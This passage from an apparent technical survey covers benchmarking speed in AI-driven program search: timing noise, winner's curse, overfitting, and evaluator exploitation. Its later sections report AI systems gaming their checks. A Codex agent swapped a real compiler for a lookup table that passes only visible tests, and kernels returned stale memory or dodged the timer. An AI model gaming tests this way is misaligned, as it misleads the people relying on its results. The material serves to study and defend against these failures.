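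The proofs didn't protect against mistakes in the specifications. Some agents lowered their score without improving the program by exploiting the way a specification counted one type of gate, and the researchers had to revise the specification. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness with a standard format that ties the claims about correctness and resource use to a single run of the program. Once people had audited the shared framework, they had to review less than 1 percent of the imported code for each of nine quantum algorithms, and that portion included the problem statement.

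## Measuring speed

An algorithm uses the same number of multiplications on every computer, but its running time also depends on the machine and the conditions during the run, so running time is a noisy score. Much of the research on this problem concerns GPU kernels because they are a common target of searches for faster programs.

### Sources of variation

Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If an evaluator times a kernel in a loop, the inputs may still be in the cache from the previous run, which makes the kernel look faster than it would on new data. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems, overwrites 256 megabytes of memory before each timed run to clear the cache. But an empty cache isn't always realistic, because in a working AI model the previous kernel may have just written the data that the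 next one needs.

Chips also change their clock frequency as they heat up or reach a power limit. If the clock slows by 5 percent, a kernel that spends its time on arithmetic takes about 5 percent longer. Lin and colleagues lock the clock of their B200 GPUs at 1,500 MHz. *EdgeKernelBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested phones and small circuit boards, timed each candidate in a pair with its baseline and balanced which ran first. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the candidate 9, and heat adds 10 percent to both times, they become 11 and 9.9, but their ratio is still 1.11.

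Other processes can interrupt a run and slow it down. The original KernelBench protocol averages running times, which varied by less than 3 percent in its tests. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, found that the variation was sometimes higher in long searches, so they used the median instead. If 49 runs take 1 millisecond and one takes 11, the mean is 1.2 milliseconds but the median is still 1.

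The first few runs are often slow because the machine is still loading code and allocating memory, so evaluators discard some warm-up runs. KernelFoundry, Intel's evolutionary search system for kernels, warms up for at least one second and then measures for at least one more (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, *KernelFoundry*, 2026).

For very short kernels, launch time can hide an improvement. Suppose launching takes 10 microseconds and a better kernel cuts the work itself from 4 microseconds to 2. The total falls from 14 to 12, so a kernel that is twice as fast appears only 1.17 times as fast. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran in microseconds and enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One problem's runtime rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

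The compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a new version can change the speed of programs that nobody has edited, including the baseline. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the versions of the GPU driver, NVIDIA's programming tools and PyTorch, the software library that supplies the reference programs.

A kernel's speed depends partly on the shape of its input because kernels divide their work into blocks. Eight blocks of 128 columns exactly cover a matrix with 1,024 columns, but a matrix with 1,025 needs a ninth block that is almost empty. SOL-ExecBench times most kernels on about 16 sizes. Gallego (2026) found in *Gaming Without an Attacker* that 16 of 53 winning kernels failed on configurations that the search hadn't used.

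Repeated timings don't show the effect of the compiler or the input shape, because these stay the same every time.

### The luckiest of a thousand candidates

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that are all equally fast and times each one once. If the random error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percent, the expected error of the luckiest reading is about 3.24 standard deviations:

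3.24 × 2% ≈ 6.5%

The search therefore appears to have found a 6.5 percent improvement, although no candidate is better than any other. This bias, often called the winner's curse, grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally fast candidates | Expected best reading, in standard deviations | Apparent gain with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |
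| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% |

Real timing errors aren't exactly normally distributed. Interruptions can only slow a program down, so if they cause most of the noise, the bias is smaller than in the table.

Candidates usually do differ in speed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. On fresh test data, the best reading overstates the winner's true gain by an average of

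(1 − h) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the number in the middle column of the table, and h is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. When all candidates are equally fast, h is 0 and the formula gives 6.5 percent again. If real differences and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 percent, then σ is about 2.83 percent and h is one half. The best of 1,000 candidates then looks 9.2 percent faster than the average candidate but is really 4.6 percent faster.

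A search that tests one change at a time has the same problem if it keeps every change that looks like an improvement. If a change makes a program 2 percent slower and the measured gain has 2 percent noise, the search will keep the change about 16 percent of the time. When it does, the change appears on average to make the program 1 percent faster.

A record that overstates a program's speed can also block later progress. If the recorded time is 6.5 percent too low, a new program that is 4 percent faster than the record holder will usually appear slower. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes this problem in a search that improved the software around a language model and measured a task score instead of running time. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search accepted them, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. In another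 run, one lucky score was so high that the search rejected the next eight candidates. The researchers now remeasure every accepted version before they test the next candidate.

### Timing the finalists again

Fresh timings remove the bias because the luck that put a candidate on the shortlist doesn't carry over to independent new runs. With 1,000 candidates, the procedure could be:

1. Time every candidate once and keep the 20 fastest.
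2. Discard those timings, time each finalist 100 times and choose the one with the best average.
3. Time the winner another 100 times and report only this last average.

The second step reduces the random error to 0.2 percent. Choosing the best of 20 equally fast finalists still adds a bias of about 0.4 percent, which the third step removes. The original timings have to be discarded, because averaging a reading that was fast by chance with three new ones would leave a quarter of its error, or about 1.6 percent.

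This takes 3,100 timings, while timing every candidate 100 times takes 100,000. At a tenth of a second each, that is about five minutes instead of almost three hours. But the shorter procedure may lose a good candidate in the first step. If one candidate is 5 percent faster than all the others, a single timing with 2 percent noise puts it among the top 20 only about two-thirds of the time. Keeping 100 finalists raises this to almost 90 percent but increases the total to 11,100 timings.

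The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which may not be true of runs made one after another. Suppose that temperature and memory layout shift every measurement in a session by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and that individual runs vary by another 1.73 percent, so that the total for a single run is still 2 percent. Averaging a hundred runs from one session reduces the error only to about 1 percent, while averaging ten runs from each of ten sessions reduces it to about 0.4 percent.

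A precaution that takes less computing time is to ignore gains below a minimum size, as *OptiML* (2026) does. This rejects many apparent gains that are due to chance, but also small real ones. Twenty successive gains of 1 percent would make a program 22 percent faster, and a search with a 2 percent threshold would probably miss most of them.

### Time, cost models and hardware limits

An evaluator can score speed by measuring running time, estimating it with a cost model, or comparing the measured time with the least time the hardware would need.

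| Signal | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time | Includes everything that slows the program on this machine | Speed on other machines and how much improvement is still possible |
| Cost model | Can give the same answer every time | Any cost that the model leaves out |
| Distance from a hardware limit | Shows the remaining room for improvement | Shortcuts that avoid some of the counted work |

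Researchers usually report time as a speedup, the baseline's time divided by the candidate's, so the result also depends on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared kernels with a version of PyTorch that used TF32, a faster and less precise number format, and added hidden tests. The average speedup of kernels written by GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so on average they were slower than the new baseline. The change of baseline mainly affected problems dominated by arithmetic, about 21 percent of the total, while the hidden tests affected about 12 percent.

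The simplest way to estimate a program's speed is to count its instructions. The count has no timing noise, but two programs with the same count can run at very different speeds. For example, summing a large matrix takes the same number of additions by row as by column. But if the computer stores the matrix row by row, the program that goes down the columns keeps jumping to distant parts of memory and may run several times slower.

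More detailed models use hardware counters, which record events such as memory transfers. *OptiML* warns that counter readings can improve while the running time gets worse, or fail to improve when the program gets faster, so its system also includes measured time in the score. Language models can also predict running times, but *GPU Forecasters* (2026) found many false positives among the predicted improvements and still needed a GPU to confirm the predictions.

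### How SOL-ExecBench calculates the limit

The name stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest a chip could possibly do a job. A kernel has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from memory. A GPU can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

T_limit = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second)

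The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices in a 16-bit format on NVIDIA's H100. The calculation takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, and a kernel that seemed to finish in 0.05 milliseconds would need almost three times the chip's peak speed.

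SOL-ExecBench automates this calculation. Its software traces the PyTorch reference program, rewrites each operation as a formula over array indices, and counts the operations and bytes. It assumes intermediate results never leave the chip, and it uses the chip's peak rates at the chosen clock frequency. For unfamiliar operations, a language model writes the conversion and checks its output against PyTorch's.

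The evaluator runs each kernel ten times to warm up and 50 times for measurement, repeats this in three trials, and takes the mean. The score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_limit) / (T_baseline − T_limit))

where T is the kernel's time. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware's limit. If the PyTorch version is very slow, a kernel can be ten times as fast and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires. Their own AI-generated kernels had a median score of 0.732 with PyTorch as the baseline.

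### When a result beats the limit

No kernel can do all the counted work in less time than the limit, so if a result is faster, the measurement, the kernel or the limit is wrong. The timer may have missed part of the run, or the kernel may have skipped part of the calculation. A correct kernel could also beat a limit based on memory traffic if some of its data were already in the cache, which is another reason to clear the cache.

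The limit can be too high because it counts the operations in the reference program, and a better algorithm may need fewer. One round of Strassen's method cuts the number of multiplications needed to multiply two large matrices by an eighth. Tam and colleagues excluded eight KernelBench problems that allow even larger savings. In one, the program multiplies two matrices and then adds up each row of the result. Adding up the weights first gives the same answer by multiplying a matrix by a vector, which takes much less computation. A kernel that used this shortcut could beat the limit without cheating.

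SOL-ExecBench uses only the shapes of the inputs, so it also misses savings that depend on their values, such as skipping zeros. Lin and colleagues treat a result beyond the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. This suits a search for new algorithms, where automatic rejection could discard the best discovery. A result within the limit can also be invalid, since a kernel can skip half its work and still be slow enough to stay within it. The limit may be unreachable in practice, because power and heat can keep a chip below its peak speed.

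### Moving a kernel to another GPU

Wiedemann and colleagues tested whether kernels run faster on the GPU they were tuned on. They ran their search separately on two Intel GPUs, one built into a laptop processor and one on a separate card, and timed each winning kernel on both. On each GPU, the kernel tuned there was faster on 14 of 20 tasks. The average speedup was 1.54 times on the laptop GPU and 1.11 times on the card. If the GPU used for tuning made no difference, at least 14 wins out of 20 would still occur on a given GPU about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

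They also took published kernels that other researchers had timed on an H100 and timed them on an older NVIDIA A6000. For single operations, the average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.42 on the H100 to 1.01 on the A6000. For sequences of operations combined into one kernel, it was 1.59 on the H100 and 1.61 on the A6000. A likely reason is that combining operations saves memory traffic on any GPU, while a gain on a single operation depends more on details of the chip.

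Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, ran kernels from several AI systems on six NVIDIA GPUs and timed PyTorch again on each for comparison. The median kernel's highest speedup across the GPUs was 2.15 times its lowest, and the largest such ratio was 21.4. On the A100, 18 percent of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76 percent on the L20. These figures show how much speedups vary between GPUs, but they don't isolate the effect of tuning a kernel for one GPU.

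The results in *CUDA-L1* (2025) look more favourable. Kernels optimized for the A100 had average speedups of 2.38 to 3.85 across the GPUs tested. A few extreme values may account for much of these averages. The largest speedup on the H100 was 368, which alone adds about 1.5 to an average over 250 kernels. The finding is also compatible with Intel's, because a kernel can beat PyTorch on a new GPU without being the best kernel for it.

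When a kernel will run on only one kind of chip, the purpose of the search is to tailor it to that chip. Wiedemann and colleagues made one operation in a small Llama model 7.9 times as fast on the Intel card, which cut the time for a full pass through the model from 0.413 to 0.38 seconds. Anyone who runs that model on that card benefits, regardless of how the kernel performs on other hardware.

Timing candidates on only one GPU becomes a defect when people present the result as a generally better algorithm or use it on a mixture of machines. Suppose kernel A has a speedup of 2 on one GPU and 0.9 on another, while kernel B has a speedup of 1.4 on both. A is the better choice for the first GPU alone. But for a workload that takes the baseline one second on each GPU, A needs 1.61 seconds in total and B needs 1.43. An evaluator that times candidates only on the first GPU will rank A higher, so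 finding the kernel with the lower total time requires timing candidates on both.

A compromise is to keep the algorithm and adjust its settings for each chip. KernelFoundry can prompt the language model for a kernel with adjustable block sizes, then time different settings on the target GPU. On a GPU where the search had already run, this tuning raised the average speedup only from 1.20 to 1.24 for single operations and from 2.05 to 2.10 for combined ones. The benefit could be larger on a GPU not used in the search, because the original block sizes may suit it poorly.

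## Overfitting to test instances and problem sizes

A kernel tuned on one GPU may be slow on another, even if every timing was accurate. The same can happen with test inputs. A search *overfits* when the evaluator scores the winning program accurately on the instances it used, but the program does worse on the instances that matter.

Evaluator exploitation differs from overfitting because it produces an invalid score. In online bin packing, for example, a program must put each item into a bin before it sees the next, using as few bins as possible. A program that reads the list of future items from the computer's memory breaks the rules, so its low bin count is invalid. If a program follows the rules but works well only on lists like those in the test set, its count is valid but it has overfitted.

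A borderline case is a packing rule with ten numerical constants, each adjusted until the rule uses the fewest bins on 20 test lists. The constants contain some information about those lists, much as stored answers would. This still counts as overfitting, because the program obeys the constraints of the packing problem and anyone who runs it on the 20 lists will get the same number of bins. With thousands of constants, a program could in effect store a packing for each list, and the distinction between overfitting and storing answers would matter much less.

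### How many test instances are enough

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator averages each candidate's score over m instances drawn independently at random. The candidate's true average is its average over everything the same source could produce. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured average of one candidate is off by ε or more is at most

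2e^(−2mε²)

With N candidates, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2m))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N scores are then within ε of their true averages. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives these margins:

| Candidates | 20 instances | 200 instances | 2,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
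| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

With 10,000 candidates and 20 instances, the margin covers more than half the scale, so the guarantee is almost useless. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, but halving it takes four times as many instances.

The formula is pessimistic because it allows for scores that range from 0 to 1. If every score lies between 0.90 and 0.95, the margins shrink to a twentieth of their size, and the margin for 20 instances falls from 0.57 to 0.028. But a search in that range usually seeks gains of 0.01 or less, so 20 instances may still be too few. The guarantee also applies only to instances from the same source, and scores on instances from a different source can differ by any amount.

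### Why a search that learns from its scores breaks the bound

The derivation assumes that all N candidates were chosen before any was scored. But in evaluator-guided search, the language model writes each new program using earlier programs' scores on the same instances.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that coin flips decide the answers to 2,000 yes-or-no questions, so no rule can be right more than half the time on new questions. A search scores 10,000 random rules on them, and almost all get between 47 and 53 percent right, as the formula predicts. The search then reverses every rule that scored below 50 percent and combines all 10,000 in a majority vote.

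Each rule is now right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote gets about 96 percent of them right. On new questions, the vote would still get 50 percent. The error of 0.46 is eight times the margin in the formula because the search built this last candidate from the other candidates' scores.

A short program can hold far less information than that vote, so limiting what the search can write restores the guarantee. Suppose every candidate is the same packing rule with two thresholds, each a whole number from 0 to 150. There are only 22,801 such rules, and they are all fixed before the search begins. The formula therefore covers all of them, whatever order the search tries them in, with a margin of 0.059 for 2,000 instances. If a candidate can be any text of 100 characters, there are about 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities and the margin is 0.37.

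Held-out instances are a simpler remedy. For one finished program and 2,000 fresh instances, the margin is 0.03, regardless of how the search found the program. This guarantee holds only the first time the instances are used. If the team sees a poor result, rewrites the prompt, reruns the search and tests on the same instances, those instances have influenced the search. The team can draw a new set each time if a random generator supplies the instances, but a year of traffic records from a real network is much harder to replace.

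### FunSearch's bin-packing rules

Besides cap sets, the 2023 FunSearch paper reported new rules for online bin packing. One came from a search on 20 lists of 120 items each, with item sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The main baseline was Best Fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what FunSearch's rule does. If an item would leave 7 or fewer units free in any bins, the rule picks one of them, roughly preferring the tightest fit. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units free, which may be a new one.

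Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when two open bins have 75 and 100 units free. Best Fit puts it in the first bin and leaves 15 units, too little for any later item because the smallest size is 20. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 40 units, enough for one or two small items.

On 1,000 lists of 500 items, this gave an average gain of 2.0 percent over Best Fit. On lists of fewer than 90 items, Best Fit did better on average. Herrmann and Pallez suggest that the strategy helps only if enough items follow to fill the spaces it leaves, and that it depends on the minimum item size of 20. If items could be as small as 5, a gap of 15 would still be useful, so there would be less reason to avoid it.

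The comparison also favoured FunSearch, because its search had examples of the item sizes, while Best Fit is a general rule that uses no such information. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on either of the size distributions that FunSearch used. Given the same information, they wrote a two-threshold rule that they report is simpler, more efficient and more general than FunSearch's. FunSearch did beat Best Fit, but this is weak evidence that it found something experts would have missed.

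### Evolved rules on other distributions

Held-out lists from the same source can't reveal this kind of overfitting. FunSearch's rule had passed that test, beating hand-designed rules on unseen lists of several lengths with the same range of item sizes. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, ranking them by the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. Some of the evolved rules came from searches on item sizes drawn from Weibull distributions, which resemble the sizes in many real scheduling problems.

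| Rule | Item sizes used in the search | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | None; designed by hand | First overall; best or tied on ten |
| FunSearch, rule described above | Uniform | Second overall; no outright win |
| FunSearch, another rule | Uniform | Eighth overall; best on one |
| FunSearch, Weibull rule | Weibull | Worst on all 12 |
| EoC | Weibull | Fourth overall; best on the Weibull dataset |
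| EoH | Weibull | Never best and never worst |

The Weibull rule from FunSearch came last even on a dataset with Weibull-distributed sizes, though that dataset used different parameters from those used to search for the rule. The first uniform rule stayed close to Best Fit on most datasets. The same search system can therefore produce both a fairly general rule and a very narrow one, and the search scores don't show which is which.

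EoC and EoH come from the same research project. EoH outperformed EoC in the project's own tests, which used five instances in each of six settings, all with Weibull-distributed sizes. On the larger benchmark, however, EoC did better, including on the Weibull dataset.

The benchmark is a demanding test for specialist rules because Sim and colleagues left out two datasets that matched those used in the searches. It measures how the rules perform on other kinds of list, so its results don't contradict the gains on the original kind.

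*HiFo-Prompt* (2025) reports more favourable results for its own evolved rule. Across several bin capacities and numbers of items, the rule stayed close to the theoretical minimum number of bins, with gaps of 0.41 and 0.42 percent on the largest problems. The test used only five lists for each combination of capacity and item count, which may be enough, since a long list averages over many packing decisions. But all the item sizes were Weibull-distributed, so the test covers new problem sizes but not new distributions.

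### Wider tests for systems software

Similar problems occur in software that manages computers. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports evolutionary searches on ten such tasks. In one, a program decides when to run a job on spot instances, which are discounted cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time, and when to pay full price to meet a deadline. Programs evolved against only one pattern of availability did worse on unseen workloads. Using more varied records of past availability reduced the problem. A simulator built on a few workloads carries the same risk.

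In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment on this task, the search used 30 percent of the traces, and the final program's average cost savings were 6 percent higher than those of the best published method. They calculated this figure on the full set, which appears to include the traces used in the search. If the improvement were 9 percent on those traces, it would be only about 4.7 percent on the others. A separate figure for the unused 70 percent would be better evidence.

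The amount of feedback in the prompt also affected the savings. Programs cut costs by 7.7 percent when the language model was given only the total cost, 13.0 percent when it was also given the five worst cases, and 10.2 percent when it was given details of every trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline from 13.0 to 10.2 percent to overfitting. That is plausible, since a model given every trace can write code for particular ones, but a long and distracting prompt could have the same effect.

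They also recommend penalizing long programs to discourage hard-coded answers. In a task with noisy network measurements, a 174-line program generalized better than an 868-line one, though the two came from different search systems, so length may not be the only reason. Coding agents can overfit to visible tests in the same way, so developers keep other tests hidden.

When a problem has symmetries, an evaluator can create more tests from the instances it already has. For example, renumbering the points of a graph doesn't change the graph, but a program may succeed only because point 1 is a good place to start. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* describes evaluators that scramble each instance several times at random and typically use the worst score. A program that succeeds on exactly half of the numberings would pass ten independent scrambles only about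 once in a thousand attempts. Scrambling removes dependence on the numbering but doesn't show how the program handles a different graph.

Testing on a wider range of instances also makes each evaluation more expensive. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function by asking a language model questions about it. They tested each program on about 100 functions, so that a program specialized in one type of function couldn't get a high score by luck. This took hundreds of model calls per program, and the team could afford only very cheap models, which often gave wrong answers.

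### One size or every size

Problem sizes aren't random draws from a source, so the formula for the margin can't be used to predict whether a program that is right for every n up to 50 will be right for n = 51. Joining n points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n from 1 to 5. A program that doubles the count with each added point is right for all five sizes, but it gives 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31.

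A record at one size sometimes carries over to another. The scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices also works when each entry is a 4×4 block, so it multiplies 16×16 complex matrices with 48² = 2,304 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 2,401. But the 4×4 scheme doesn't directly help find the best scheme for 5×5 matrices.

Another of the 67 problems in the AlphaEvolve study produced a record that doesn't carry over to larger sizes. The goal was to choose as many points as possible from a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The best known sets had 28 points on the 16×16 grid, 56 on the 32×32 grid and 110 on the 64×64 grid. The pattern suggested that 112 was possible on the 64×64 grid, and earlier researchers had looked for such a set for months. AlphaEvolve found one after a few days, with advice from the team about its likely symmetry. The set proves that 112 is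 possible, but it doesn't show how to find 224 points on the 128×128 grid.

Programs found by automated search can also be specific to particular problem sizes. For the problem of spreading points evenly over a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues found that programs often treated certain small numbers of points as special cases and used a general optimization routine for the rest.

### Generalizer mode

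In what the team calls generalizer mode, the evaluator scores each program on many problem sizes and averages the scores, so a program that hard-codes the answer for one size gains little.

A simple test was to stack n identical blocks so that the top one extends as far as possible beyond the edge of a table. The greatest overhang, in block lengths, is

½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

AlphaEvolve found the correct form after one or two rounds. But the formula is well known, so even though the team tried to disguise the problem, the model may have recalled it instead of working it out from small cases.

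Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025×2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Here is a solution for a 4×4 grid, with a letter for each tile and dots for the uncovered squares:

```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

It uses five tiles, while a simple general method uses 2n − 2, which is six for n = 4. The true minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 2025, the minimum is 2,112 tiles, while the simple method uses 4,048.

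The evaluator counted the tiles and added a penalty for overlaps or for rows and columns with the wrong number of uncovered squares. The prompt specified a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 36 and 2025. AlphaEvolve found optimal constructions for all perfect squares. Some programs built them directly, while others happened to work without identifying the principle behind them.

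One such program gave inconsistent results at other sizes. Georgiev and colleagues explain that the best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the best one for all n, and that the score did not reward finding the second. Only 45 of the first 2,025 whole numbers are perfect squares, so a program could get a perfect score and still be wrong for almost 98 percent of these sizes. The search also found only the construction. It did not prove that fewer tiles are impossible, which is the harder part of the problem.

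Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalized better when the prompt showed the best earlier solutions only for small n. They observed this on several problems, including the blocks and the tiles, but did not measure the size of the effect. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas. A possible explanation is that a program can solve small cases by brute force, leaving a clean pattern for the model to extend. The evaluator should still test many sizes, even when the prompt shows only small ones. They also found that searching several related sizes and dimensions together improved results, because a method that works for one is often a good start for the next.

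### When overfitting is harmless

If the goal is to solve a single instance, performance on other instances doesn't matter. The 512-point cap set would be just as good if the program that built it failed in every other dimension. The olympiad problem was only about n = 2025, which is a perfect square, so poor results at other sizes didn't affect the answer.

A specialized rule can also be useful when the same kind of instance recurs. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. If the rule saves 2 percent of the bins, it pays for itself once a company has spent between $40,000 and $70,000 on bins. The saving lasts only while the mix of item sizes stays similar, so the company would need to keep comparing the rule with Best Fit on recent orders.

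## Exploiting the evaluator

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined the problem behind evaluator exploitation. They call a proxy *hackable* if some change raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. This definition covers more than bugs in the evaluator. It also applies to a packing rule that improves on the test lists but does worse on all others.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran a search for a C compiler in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex could see one set of tests while a second set stayed hidden. At one point the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It then ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up answers in this table, and it passed 97 percent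 of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose it because its visible score was higher.

A crude proxy isn't necessarily hackable. Suppose the circle-packing evaluator rounded every sum of radii down to one decimal place. Packings with sums of 2.54 and 2.58 would both score 2.5, so the search would get less guidance, but no change could raise the score while lowering the sum. For a finite set of programs, unhackable proxies such as this rounded sum exist. Zhao and colleagues describe the 2022 result as a proof that almost no proxy is unhackable, but the strict version of that theorem covers all random mixtures of behaviours.

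### Why no intent is needed

A search keeps whatever scores best, whether the score comes from a better program or a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose one edit in 10,000 causes a timing error that makes a program look 100 times as fast. Genuine improvements of a few percent may be far more common, but after 50,000 edits there is a 99 percent chance that at least one has caused the error, and the search will then keep that program over any genuine improvement.

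STOKE edited machine code at random, without a model that could intend anything, but on some tasks its score still favoured programs that always returned zero. Language models can find flaws faster than random edits because they can reason about how a test works. The table of stored compiler outputs seems unlikely to have arisen by accident. But the evaluator's score doesn't depend on how an idea arose, so both kinds of search need the same protection.

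### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes GPU kernels and then speeds them up by evolutionary search. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186. They claimed speedups of 50x or more for a few operations. They also released over 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

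The evaluator ran each kernel, compared its output with that of the PyTorch reference, and timed it if the two agreed within a tolerance. The system then showed the language model up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round. Successful kernels also went into an archive that supplied examples for other tasks. A faulty kernel with an enormous speedup could therefore appear in the prompt as the fastest example and spread its flaw to other tasks.

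Outsiders reran the published kernels within about a day, and some of the largest speedups disappeared. A user on X found that one kernel passed the correctness check only when the reference program had run before it. Sakana soon acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologized, strengthened the evaluator and said it would revise the paper.

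The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, describes an exploit in which the reference program runs first and leaves the right answer in GPU memory. The candidate then allocates memory for its output and gets the same block. It returns without writing anything, and the evaluator reads the correct answer already there. Running the candidate first would expose the flaw, as would filling the output memory with meaningless values beforehand.

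A kernel that does no work runs in almost no time, so exploits tend to be among the largest reported speedups. A few false results at the top hardly change a median, so the median of 1.52 was much less vulnerable to them than the claims of 50-fold speedups were.

### How programs have exploited KernelBench

The exploits that the Stanford lab lists fall into four kinds, according to what the evaluator fails to check:

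| What the evaluator fails to check | What the program does |
|---|---|
| How the program gets its answer | Calls PyTorch or NVIDIA's cuBLAS library instead of doing the work in a new kernel |
| Whether the new kernel runs | Contains a new kernel but never calls it |
| Whether the output is new | Does nothing and returns memory that already holds the answer |
| Whether the timer covers all the work | Finishes the calculation after the timer has stopped |

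Timing exploits are possible because a GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at once. Suppose a kernel takes 5 milliseconds on one stream, but the timer waits only for another, empty stream. The timer may stop after 0.01 milliseconds, so the kernel looks 500 times as fast as it is. The output is still correct if the evaluator reads it after the calculation has finished.

Calling cuBLAS counts as exploitation only under some objectives. A company that wants the fastest possible program should be glad to use a good library. But if the aim is to discover a new kernel, or to train a model to write kernels, calling the library doesn't achieve it.

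Training adds to the problem because it repeatedly rewards an easy exploit. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write kernels. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A program that copied the PyTorch reference would therefore earn about 1.3.

Honest attempts at first scored much lower than copying. With eight rounds of refinement, the untrained model produced a correct kernel only 11 percent of the time, and its average speedup, counting failures as zero, was 0.08. That corresponds to an average score of about 0.11, less than a tenth of what copying would score. Baronio and colleagues therefore added strict rules, including one that only kernels written entirely in CUDA count. They also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled, but the model then produced kernels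 that compiled but were incorrect.

### Gains on the visible score only

Anecdotes don't show how often exploitation happens. Researchers at Weco AI, which develops the research agent AIDE, tried to measure this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix to *SpecBench*. The Weco researchers gave three language models up to 100 steps to improve a program, with a visible score to guide the search and a hidden score to judge the result.

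On 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a complete model that used it. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, a programming contest benchmark, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. By this measure, 73.8 percent of the KernelBench results and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking.

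Longer searches made the problem worse on KernelBench. According to the abstract, the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4 percent after ten steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The full text instead presents these figures as the share of tasks that improved on the visible score minus the share that improved on the hidden one. Under either reading, the later steps mostly added gains that didn't appear in the hidden score.

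The criterion can also count real improvements as reward hacking. Doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for 1 percent of training time speeds up training by only about 0.5 percent. If the measurement has 1 percent noise, training will appear no faster about 31 percent of the time, and the kernel will count as a hack.

Some kernels failed in training for more serious reasons. The researchers mention edits that turned off gradients, which a model needs in order to learn, and others that handled only a narrow set of input shapes. Whether turning off gradients is a fault depends on the kernel's purpose. Lange and colleagues wanted kernels for running finished models, which don't need gradients. The ALE-Bench results are mostly evidence of overfitting to the visible cases.

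### Exploitation or unfinished work

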